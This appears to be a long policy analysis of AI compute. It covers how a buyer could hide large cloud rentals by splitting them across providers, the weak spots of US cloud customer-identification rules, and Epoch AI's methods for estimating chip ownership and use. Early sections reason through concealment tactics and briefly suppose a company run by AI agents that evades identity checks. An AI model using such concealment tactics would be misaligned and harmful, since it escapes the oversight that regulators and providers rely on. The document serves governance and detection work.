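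Splitting rented machines among several providers makes it harder to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the links between providers are usually far slower than those inside a data center. Separate clusters are much better suited to running thousands of copies of an existing model. A company that mainly needed to run AI agents could therefore hide its computing more easily than one training a large model.

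Relying on agents would also reduce a common source of leaks, because a company with three employees has fewer people who might talk to reporters, as one of Megaspeed's did. The company would still need a legal owner, bank accounts and people to sign for it, and the providers' staff might become curious about it.

If the parent were Chinese, splitting the order ten ways would not avoid the November rule, because each share of 1,000 H100e is about 15.8 million TPP, above the threshold. The company would need at least 14 unlinked data centers, and other Chinese tenants at any of them could use up some of the allowance.

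### Where concealment becomes hard

An order for 500,000 H100e would be about as large as the Stargate campus in Abilene as it stood in March 2026. Renting that much computing for a year at the same prices would cost between $9.1 billion and $23.1 billion.

| Public source | 10,000 H100e, one provider | 10,000 H100e, ten providers | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's customer note | No trace | No trace | Perhaps the provider, unnamed |
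| Customs records | Perhaps the provider, if the chips went abroad | Perhaps some of the providers | Billions of dollars of imports, if the records are on sale |
| Provider's accounts | An unnamed customer, if the provider is small | Probably nothing | An unnamed customer at almost any neocloud |
| Power and building records | No trace | No trace | One or more very large sites |
| Tenant's own records | Company registration | Ten company registrations | Signs of very large fundraising or revenue |

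The buildings would be the hardest thing to hide. The chips would need between 410 and 730 megawatts of IT power, and outsiders already track sites of that size. They might not know the tenant, but they would know the site was in use and could start eliminating candidates.

The order could still be too small to appear in Nvidia's accounts. About 198,000 GB200 chips would bring Nvidia between $6.5 billion and $8.3 billion, below the $9.6 billion disclosure threshold for the July 2026 quarter. A provider that had already bought other chips might cross that threshold.

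Few neoclouds could take on a contract like this without a visible change in their accounts. The tenant would use a large part of the power CoreWeave had active in early 2026. The rent would be close to CoreWeave's annual revenue at the low price and more than twice as much at the high one. Investors would want to know who the tenant was and whether it could keep paying. The size of the payments could also reveal the tenant's identity, as it did with SpaceX's "Customer B".

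The tenant would also need a large source of funding. A year's rent would equal roughly one to two quarters of Anthropic's entire computing and infrastructure expense, at its rate in the quarter ending in September 2026. A company with no well-known product would have to raise that money from investors or lenders, and fundraising on that scale usually attracts press coverage.

Splitting the order among ten providers would help hide the buyer, but not nearly as much as before. Each provider would supply 50,000 H100e for $0.9 billion to $2.3 billion a year. Amazon could add such a customer without an obvious change in its accounts, but there are only a handful of hyperscalers. At a provider of CoreWeave's size, a customer renting between 23,000 and 57,000 H100e, depending on the price, would account for 10 percent of revenue.

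Hiding rented computing probably starts to get difficult at a few tens of thousands of H100e per neocloud, and it becomes very difficult at several hundred thousand in total. Outsiders would learn that the computing existed well before they learned who was renting it. The best place to hide 500,000 H100e would be inside a company that already had several times as many, because it could repurpose its own chips without signing a contract with anyone.

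### Rules for identifying cloud customers

The American attempt to make cloud companies identify their customers began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting servers in the United States and abandoning them before investigators arrived. A January 2021 executive order required the Commerce Department to write identification rules, and an October 2023 order added reporting requirements for AI.

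The proposal Commerce published in January 2024 would have required American providers of rented computing, and foreign companies that resold it, to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, contact information and network addresses and, if the customer was a company, identify its beneficial owners, including anyone who owned at least 25 percent. A provider would also have had to notify Commerce if a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

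The proposal still appears to be only a proposal. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the AI reporting. Later measures have dealt mostly with China and exports:

- The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came with guidance that cloud companies should, in some cases, ask whether a customer planned to export the model it was training (Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025)). The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.
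- A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on licensed chip exports to China makes "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" a condition. The company that receives the chips must use them to prevent unauthorized remote access.
- The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud access, passed the House in January 2026. On December 4, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, still listed it among legislation on the way.
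- The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

Of these rules, only the November 2026 rule now imposes a broad duty on data centers outside China. They must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from China and the other listed countries. The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the license requirement if Commerce gets monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

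No general American rule requires a cloud company to establish who is behind every large rental. The imaginary company above would therefore face ordinary sanctions screening and whatever checks its providers chose to make for commercial reasons.

#### Arguments over identity checks

Supporters argue that controls on chips make little sense if companies that can't buy them can rent them. Josh Gottheimer, one of the Cloud Security Act's sponsors, objects to adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy". A more general argument, which also applies to American tenants, is that the provider is the one party that always deals with whoever opened the account, so its records are the natural place to start an investigation. Banks already have to identify their customers, and renting 10,000 H100e costs more than most bank accounts will ever hold.

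The main privacy objection to identity checks is that they would create large collections of sensitive data about people who had done nothing wrong. Thieves could steal the data, and governments could use it for other purposes. Companies may also have good commercial reasons to keep a new project secret from a cloud provider that competes with them. A high threshold, such as 12 million TPP, would address much of this by leaving out students, hobbyists and most small startups.

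Cost is a weaker objection for large rentals, since even a very thorough check would be cheap compared with a $180 million contract. But tracing ownership can take a long time. When Commerce tried to extend its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, Joseph Hoefer, who works for a lobbying firm with technology clients, warned about American companies "tied up chasing ownership records" (Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025)). Cloud companies would face the same task whenever a customer belonged to a chain of holding companies.

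Foreign providers are a harder problem because a customer with something to hide could rent from them if only American cloud companies had to check identities. The November rule addresses this by also applying to data centers abroad that use American technology, which gives foreign operators a reason to comply if they want more Nvidia chips. The rule has less influence over operators that have all the chips they need or use Chinese ones. Other governments may also resent it. Singapore responded by studying the rule, which could end the region's data center boom, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026).

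Shell companies can defeat a check that relies on what the customer declares. Megaspeed's ownership satisfied Nvidia's compliance team, and the tenant in the Malaysian case had local directors. The November rule applies when a supplier has "knowledge" of a prohibited use, which under US export law includes awareness that such use is highly probable. This standard discourages suppliers from ignoring obvious warning signs, but it does little against a well-prepared front company.

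A company run by AI agents could pass a cloud provider's identity checks without lying. These checks establish who owns and formally controls a company, and the owner might be a real person with a valid passport who has handed every decision to the agents. To catch this, the provider would have to ask what the computing is for and compare the answer with the customer's apparent business.

The 2024 proposal also would not have exposed the company that used ten providers, even if all ten subsidiaries had been foreign. Each provider would have kept its own customer records and seen only one verified customer with 1,000 H100e. Linking the ten subsidiaries would require a central office that received reports of large rentals and matched owners and payment accounts across providers. That would be much more effective than separate checks, but the privacy objection would be much stronger because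 the government would have a list of nearly everyone doing large-scale AI work.

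## Estimates of who owns and who uses AI chips

No public register lists who owns the world's AI chips. The closest substitutes are two Epoch AI datasets, one on the companies that own chips and one on the developers that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates most of the ownership figures by attributing chipmakers' revenue to the companies that ultimately paid it.

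### Dividing Nvidia's sales among owners

The first step is to estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold. Epoch AI uses the company's earnings commentary to divide its revenue among chip models, then divides each model's revenue by an average price from press and analyst reports. It estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) attributes about half of all AI chips, and over 66 percent of their total computing power, to Nvidia.

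The next step is to work out how much of this went to each hyperscaler. Nvidia often tells investors what share of its data center revenue came from its largest cloud customers, but it does not always include the same companies in that group.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's description | Share of data center revenue | Companies, as Epoch AI reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | Roughly 45% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
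| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% | The same four |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | Just under 50% | The same four |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% | The same four |
| January 2026 | Top five cloud providers and hyperscalers | Slightly over 50% | The same four and Meta |

Meta has no cloud business, so on this reading it appears only in the last row. Adding Meta to the July 2025 figure would bring it to about 60 percent, so the hyperscalers' share fell by January, even though the two statements sound similar. Epoch AI assumes that the percentages include chips bought through server makers, because direct purchases alone would be unlikely to reach half.

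Epoch AI splits the total among companies using estimates by Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. Bloomberg estimates shares of Nvidia's total revenue, and Omdia estimates numbers of chips.

| Company | Bloomberg, January 2025 | Omdia, chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI, share of data center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
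| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | About 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | About 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | About 9% |
| Oracle | No estimate | 125,000 | About 5% | 7–8% |

The 2024 column is mostly an average of the two analysts' figures, converted to shares of data center revenue, which made up about 88 percent of Nvidia's total revenue. Epoch AI had no comparable estimates for 2025, so it adjusted the earlier ones to fit Nvidia's statements and the hyperscalers' capital spending.

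Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from 11 percent to 13 percent for 2025 because of Meta's capital spending. At 11 percent, the portion of that spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was investing heavily in AI. At 13 percent, Meta would have bought about $25 billion of Nvidia hardware, or 35 percent of its $72 billion in capital spending. Microsoft's estimated share of 21 percent comes to about $41 billion, or 37 percent of its roughly $110 billion in capital spending. Epoch AI also estimated the purchases from capital spending alone and got about 11 percent for Meta and 18 percent for Microsoft, so either share could be off by two or three points.

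Amazon's and Google's capital spending is a poor check on estimates of their Nvidia purchases, because Amazon also builds warehouses and Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion in 2025 on its own TPUs. The best evidence that both were still buying heavily from Nvidia is a January 2025 report in The Information that each of the four largest hyperscalers had ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, or about 5 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue for the year. Buyers canceled or delayed some of those orders.

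Oracle's share has the least evidence behind it. The 2024 estimate relies on Omdia alone, and the 2025 estimate relies on Oracle's capital spending, which was about half of Meta's. That ratio would give Oracle a 6 percent share, but Epoch AI raised the figure because Oracle leases its buildings and spends the "vast majority" of its capital on equipment. By this estimate, Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. The Stargate campus in Abilene had about 250,000 installed by September, or about half of that total, which is plausible for one very large site.

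### Correcting for the hyperscalers' discount

A buyer's share of revenue differs slightly from its share of chips because the largest buyers pay less per chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less for servers than two groups of neoclouds do.

Suppose Nvidia sells a million chips, half of them to hyperscalers at $36,000 each and half to everyone else at $40,000 each. The hyperscalers spend $18 billion of the $38 billion total, or 47.4 percent. An analyst who assumed they also bought 47.4 percent of the chips would estimate their purchases at 474,000 chips instead of 500,000.

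To correct for this, let *P* be the full price, *d* the hyperscalers' discount and *h* their share of the chips. The average price is:

hP(1 − d) + (1 − h)P = P(1 − hd)

Hyperscalers pay P(1 − d). Dividing the average price by theirs gives the factor by which to raise their chip count:

(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

If *h* is 0.5 and the discount is 5 percent, the factor is 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03. With a 10 percent discount, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which would raise the analyst's estimate from 474,000 chips to 500,000. The correction matters less than the uncertainty in the shares, since increasing Meta's share from 11 to 13 percent raises its chip count by 18 percent.

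### The uncertainty and the result

Epoch AI expresses its uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input, such as a chip's price or Microsoft's share, from a range the researchers consider plausible. The simulation calculates each owner's holdings from those values and repeats the process many times. The published estimate is the median result, and the 90 percent interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

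Such an interval reflects only the uncertainties that the researchers included, such as the range of chip prices, and does not cover mistakes in the calculation. In April 2026, for example, Epoch AI (2026) disclosed that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 percent.

Epoch AI uses different methods for other owners and chipmakers. It assigns all TPUs through 2025 to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. It estimates xAI's holdings from the capacity of its data centers. For AMD's chips it again relies on Omdia, which estimated that Meta bought about half of one leading model in 2024 and Microsoft bought 30 percent. Epoch AI doubts that two buyers could have taken so much, so it treats those shares as high and uses a range of 30 to 60 percent for Meta in 2025. AMD chips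 make up about a fifth of Meta's estimated fleet.

Across all these chips, Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and anything they rented abroad.

The rule for TPUs will be harder to apply in 2026. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to buy about a gigawatt of them, roughly 600,000 chips. But AI XPV Platform, the financing company described earlier, is buying more than a gigawatt of TPUs to lease to Anthropic. Epoch AI attributes ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", so it could reasonably list these chips under either company.

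### CoreWeave, from megawatts to chips

CoreWeave's chips are easier to estimate than a hyperscaler's because it has disclosed both its number of GPUs and the power they use. It had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024. That is an increase of 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per added GPU. Nearly all the new chips must have been Hoppers, since Blackwell sales had barely begun. Epoch AI gets almost the same number, 1,454 watts, from Hopper server specifications.

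In 2025, CoreWeave reported only its power capacity, which reached 420, 470, 590 and 850 megawatts at the end of successive quarters. Epoch AI converted the 490 megawatts added that year into chips by assuming that CoreWeave bought the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China. It used 1,472 watts per Hopper and 2,080 or 2,258 watts per Blackwell, depending on the version.

The result was about 247,000 new GPUs. The power and H100e totals imply that about 60,000 were Hoppers and 187,000 were Blackwells. Including the earlier chips, CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs in operation at the end of 2025, equal to 781,000 H100e.

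CoreWeave probably also had chips waiting for data center space that would open in early 2026. Including them brings Epoch AI's estimate to about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 811,000 to 866,000.

Epoch AI puts the waiting chips at 79,000, but adding them to the 497,000 gives 576,000, which does not match the published total. The 79,000 may be the number for the whole first quarter of 2026, since that many Blackwells would need about 170 megawatts, and 145 to 200 megawatts were expected for the quarter. Under Epoch AI's method, only about 40 percent of those chips, or about 32,000, should have arrived by the end of December. Using 32,000 instead gives 529,000 GPUs and 861,000 H100e, close to the published totals, so the final estimate seems sound.

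CoreWeave's revenue provides a check on the estimate of its fleet. Epoch AI assumed that customers paid $2 an hour for a Hopper chip and $3 for a Blackwell, and that CoreWeave rented out its chips 80 percent of the time. The estimated fleet would then have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. This rules out a very large error, but a different assumption about use could hide a moderate one, since the same fleet would have earned about $5.5 billion if rented out 90 percent of the time.

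The interval for the chips in operation, 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, looks too narrow. CoreWeave was among the first companies to offer Blackwells, so it may have bought more of them than Nvidia's average customer. In the extreme case where all of its 2025 additions were Blackwells, the fleet would have reached about 827,000 H100e, which is outside the interval but only 6 percent above the central estimate.

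### From owners to users

In September 2026, Epoch AI released estimates of the computing power available to AI developers for research, training and running models. The data in the latest release still end in December 2025.

| Developer | Median, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
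| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A power estimate by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Chip counts at its data centers |

SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI. Its row comes from Epoch AI's documentation. The launch announcement gives a different estimate, with a median of 615,000 H100e and an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. The two ranges probably come from different versions of the model, since the documentation lists 554,000 H100e at SpaceX's two Colossus sites alone.

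The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world total, the five developers used roughly 30 percent of it. Epoch AI had similarly concluded in May 2026 that most AI computing power probably goes to other uses, such as recommending videos and advertisements and renting chips to ordinary businesses.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

Of the five, only OpenAI has published its total power capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023, 0.6 for the end of 2024 and 1.9 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent chance that these figures refer to IT power. If they also include power for cooling and other building systems, OpenAI's total for 2025 would be just over 1 million H100e instead of 1.74 million.

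Epoch AI also estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from the company's reported spending on cloud computing. Using spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and typical rental prices, it estimates 1.64 million H100e at the end of that year, 6 percent below the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, with 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because its main source is a competitor. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42 percent as much as OpenAI. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Trainium chips and TPUs than OpenAI paid for Nvidia chips.

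Amazon's data centers provide some independent support. Epoch AI estimates that an Indiana campus built for Anthropic had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above 1 million H100e is believable.

Anthropic's interval overlaps with OpenAI's, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had much less computing power. Some errors would shift both companies' estimates in the same direction. For instance, if Nvidia's chips need more power than assumed in the model, both totals should be lower, and OpenAI could still be ahead.

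#### Why DeepMind is harder to estimate than SpaceXAI

The top of DeepMind's interval is about 2.5 times the bottom, compared with 1.3 times for SpaceXAI. The difference comes mainly from what each parent company does with its chips.

SpaceX gave investors details of its two Colossus sites, and Epoch AI assumes that SpaceX's AI unit used all the capacity at both until Anthropic became a tenant in May 2026. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells. The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 Blackwells, bringing the two sites to 554,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The main uncertainty is whether part of another 110,000-chip phase was running by December 31. Epoch AI puts the chance of that at one in three. Smaller sites and rented chips probably add between 30,000 and 122,000 H100e.

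For DeepMind, the estimate has to start with Google's whole fleet of about 5 million H100e. Epoch AI assumes that about 69 percent of it was installed and running, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has indicated that about half of its AI computing went to its cloud business. DeepMind's models use some of that half, because businesses reach them through Google Cloud. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the rest, for an overall share of 46 percent:

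0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

Forty-six percent of Google's 3.42 million H100e would give DeepMind about 1.6 million. But the two percentages behind that share are largely guesses, with plausible ranges of 20 to about 60 percent for the cloud half and 40 to 80 percent for the other half. The low values would give DeepMind about 1.0 million H100e and the high values about 2.4 million. Uncertainty about the split within Google therefore accounts for almost the entire interval, even without counting uncertainty about how many chips Google owns.

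SemiAnalysis estimates that about 40 percent of Google's computing went to training DeepMind's models. This is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because if half went to the cloud business and 40 percent to training, only 10 percent would remain for running DeepMind's consumer products, search, advertising, maps and everything else. But the two figures may use different units, since Google did not specify whether it was measuring money, power or computing speed.

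Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's main AI research division, presents the same problem because Meta also needs large numbers of chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share of Meta's working chips at 33 to 80 percent, a range it calls "vibe-sy". The estimate is based partly on a podcast in which commentators said that 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs went to recommendations.

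### How quickly the figures go out of date

As of December 2026, the user estimates are a year old, and the ranking has probably changed. Epoch AI estimated that SpaceX's fleet had reached 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, with about 1.1 million left for its own AI unit after Anthropic's rental. Google was due to start renting another 280,000 H100e in October.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's computing spending has grown fourfold a year. At $2 per H100e-hour, the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026 would rent about 2.3 million H100e for that quarter, almost twice the December 2025 median. The true number could be lower, because some of the money went to other infrastructure and to expensive short-term rentals. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 total.

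Chip owners' totals are changing just as fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Google's entire TPU stock was equivalent to about 3.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

### Tests against later disclosures

A few companies have since published figures that can be used to check the estimates. The worst error was in the estimate for Amazon. Epoch AI (2026) had inferred from the size of Amazon's data centers for Anthropic that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but cut the number to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes. The 1.1 million chip difference equals about 720,000 H100e, more than SpaceXAI's estimated fleet.

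Nvidia first reported a Hyperscale revenue line the month after Epoch AI wrote up its method, and this line can be used to check the hyperscalers' combined share. Hyperscale revenue was $105.6 billion in fiscal 2026, or 54.5 percent of data center revenue, before Nvidia added the company that is probably SpaceX to the category. That total should include all five hyperscalers and possibly other companies.

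Epoch AI's shares for the five companies add up to 59 or 60 percent for most of the year and 53 percent in the last quarter, an average of about 57 percent. That is nearly three percentage points higher than Nvidia's figure, a difference of more than $5 billion of hardware. The error is modest, and Nvidia's figure still supports the basic finding that these companies bought more than half of its data center products.

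The quarterly pattern fits less well. In the quarter to April 2025, the original Hyperscale line was only 45 percent of data center revenue. But Nvidia told investors at the time that large cloud providers made up just under 50 percent, which Epoch AI reads as excluding Meta. On that reading, four companies would have a larger share than the same four plus Meta, which is impossible. Either Nvidia's earlier phrase included another cloud company, or Nvidia later changed how it assigned indirect sales. Either way, the meaning of Nvidia's "about 50 percent" is less certain than the estimates assume.

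Even when it is clear which customers are counted, "about half" is vague enough to leave a large number of chips unaccounted for. *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers* (Estrada, 2026) covers Nvidia's results for the quarter to July 2026. The table Nvidia published with those results lists other customers at 45.3 percent. The difference from exactly half is $4.2 billion, which would buy between 100,000 and 127,000 GB200 chips at the revenue per chip used earlier.

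#### Omdia and the companies' own plans

Omdia's estimates for 2024 are difficult to test because the buyers rarely disclosed their purchases. Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 chips, a third fewer than the 340,000 Hoppers Meta had planned to buy. Meta may have fallen short of its plan, or Omdia may have counted only part of the year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024. Meta's planned purchases would be 12.5 percent of that total, and Omdia's figure would be about 8 percent. The 11 percent in the ownership estimate is between the two.

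Omdia's ranking has better support than its numbers. The Information reported that sources at Nvidia had named Microsoft as Nvidia's biggest customer in 2024, which matches Omdia's ranking of Microsoft first, but there is no similar check for Oracle.

Meta said in January 2024 that it expected to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Nvidia chips came to the equivalent of 603,000 H100s and its AMD chips to another 220,000. Meta's target seems to have covered all of its chips, so its closeness to the Nvidia figure alone does not confirm the estimate. The target was also a forecast, so even an exact match would not establish what Meta bought.

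### How much analysts have observed directly

Another approach is to count individual supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) drew on a database of known systems that included their owners and locations. Tech Jack Solutions reports that, according to Epoch AI's documentation, the database covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance. The known systems are also unlikely to be typical, because companies announce the systems they are proud of but may never announce a cluster in a rented data center.

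Coverage has since improved. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a newer collection of data from satellite images and permits. By September 2026, the collection covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing power. Estimates for more than half of the total still come from dividing revenue by prices.

### The quarter without an owner

Epoch AI can't assign roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power to a particular owner. That would be about 3.3 million H100e, nearly twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The 500,000 H100e order imagined in the previous section would be only 15 percent of this unassigned computing power, and the company with 10,000 H100e would account for 0.3 percent.

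Epoch AI says smaller neoclouds may own most of this remainder, although one of its sources suggests that the well-known ones do not. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. If that refers to computing power, those 15 had less than 852,000 H100e between them. Tesla reported another 120,000. More than 2.3 million H100e would then belong to Asian cloud companies, even smaller neoclouds, laboratories, other businesses and holders of smuggled chips. At the median estimate of 660,000 H100e, smuggled chips would make up a fifth of the whole remainder.

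Nvidia gives some information about these buyers under the label "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States promote. These projects made up about 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025 (about $29 billion). But companies own most of the projects, and many of those companies are neoclouds, so adding sovereign AI chips to neocloud chips would count many of them twice.

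The unassigned remainder is what is left after subtracting the named owners' chips from the total, so it also includes any errors in those figures. If the hyperscalers' share is three points too high, about 400,000 H100e should move from them to the remainder. Server makers may also still have held some of the chips.

### How independent are the sources?

The estimates are less well supported than they appear because many of their sources overlap. Bloomberg's analysts, Omdia and Epoch AI can all draw on the same Nvidia earnings calls and reports of capital spending. If Nvidia described its customers loosely, all three could repeat the error and still agree.

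Some of the agreement also comes from Epoch AI's method. To compare Omdia's chip counts with Bloomberg's percentages, Epoch AI scaled the counts so that Omdia's five companies together made up 45 percent of Nvidia's revenue. This puts Microsoft's share at 18 percent, close to Bloomberg's 19. Because the scaling fixed the total, the comparison supports the ratio between Microsoft and the others but not their combined share. Epoch AI also chose the 2025 shares to fit Nvidia's statements, so they can't confirm those statements.

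The estimates draw on SemiAnalysis's figures for the hyperscalers' discount, Meta's internal split, DeepMind's share of Google's computing and the low cost of TPUs, so a bias in its reporting could affect several companies' estimates at once.

Errors can also pass from one dataset to the next. The estimates of Google's and Meta's purchases feed into the estimates for DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the mix of Nvidia models sold helps determine the totals for OpenAI and CoreWeave. Epoch AI reports that a related dataset built on its chip sales agrees with work by JP Morgan, TrendForce and others. Those comparisons support the estimated total number of chips more than the estimated division among owners.

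Evidence from outside this chain deserves more weight. CoreWeave's GPU count, SpaceX's disclosures about Colossus and Amazon's figure for Trainium2 each come from the company that runs the chips. Customs data is also partly separate from the chain. The import estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chips* (October 2026) place 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

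The 72 percent is almost identical to the hyperscalers' 71 percent, but the two measure different things. American hyperscalers own chips in other countries, and many other companies own chips in the United States. The Chinese figures are more useful to compare. China's official purchases account for just over 5 percent of the world's computing power, and the median smuggling estimate adds about 3 percent. The total of 8 or 9 percent is fairly close to the 10 percent from customs records.
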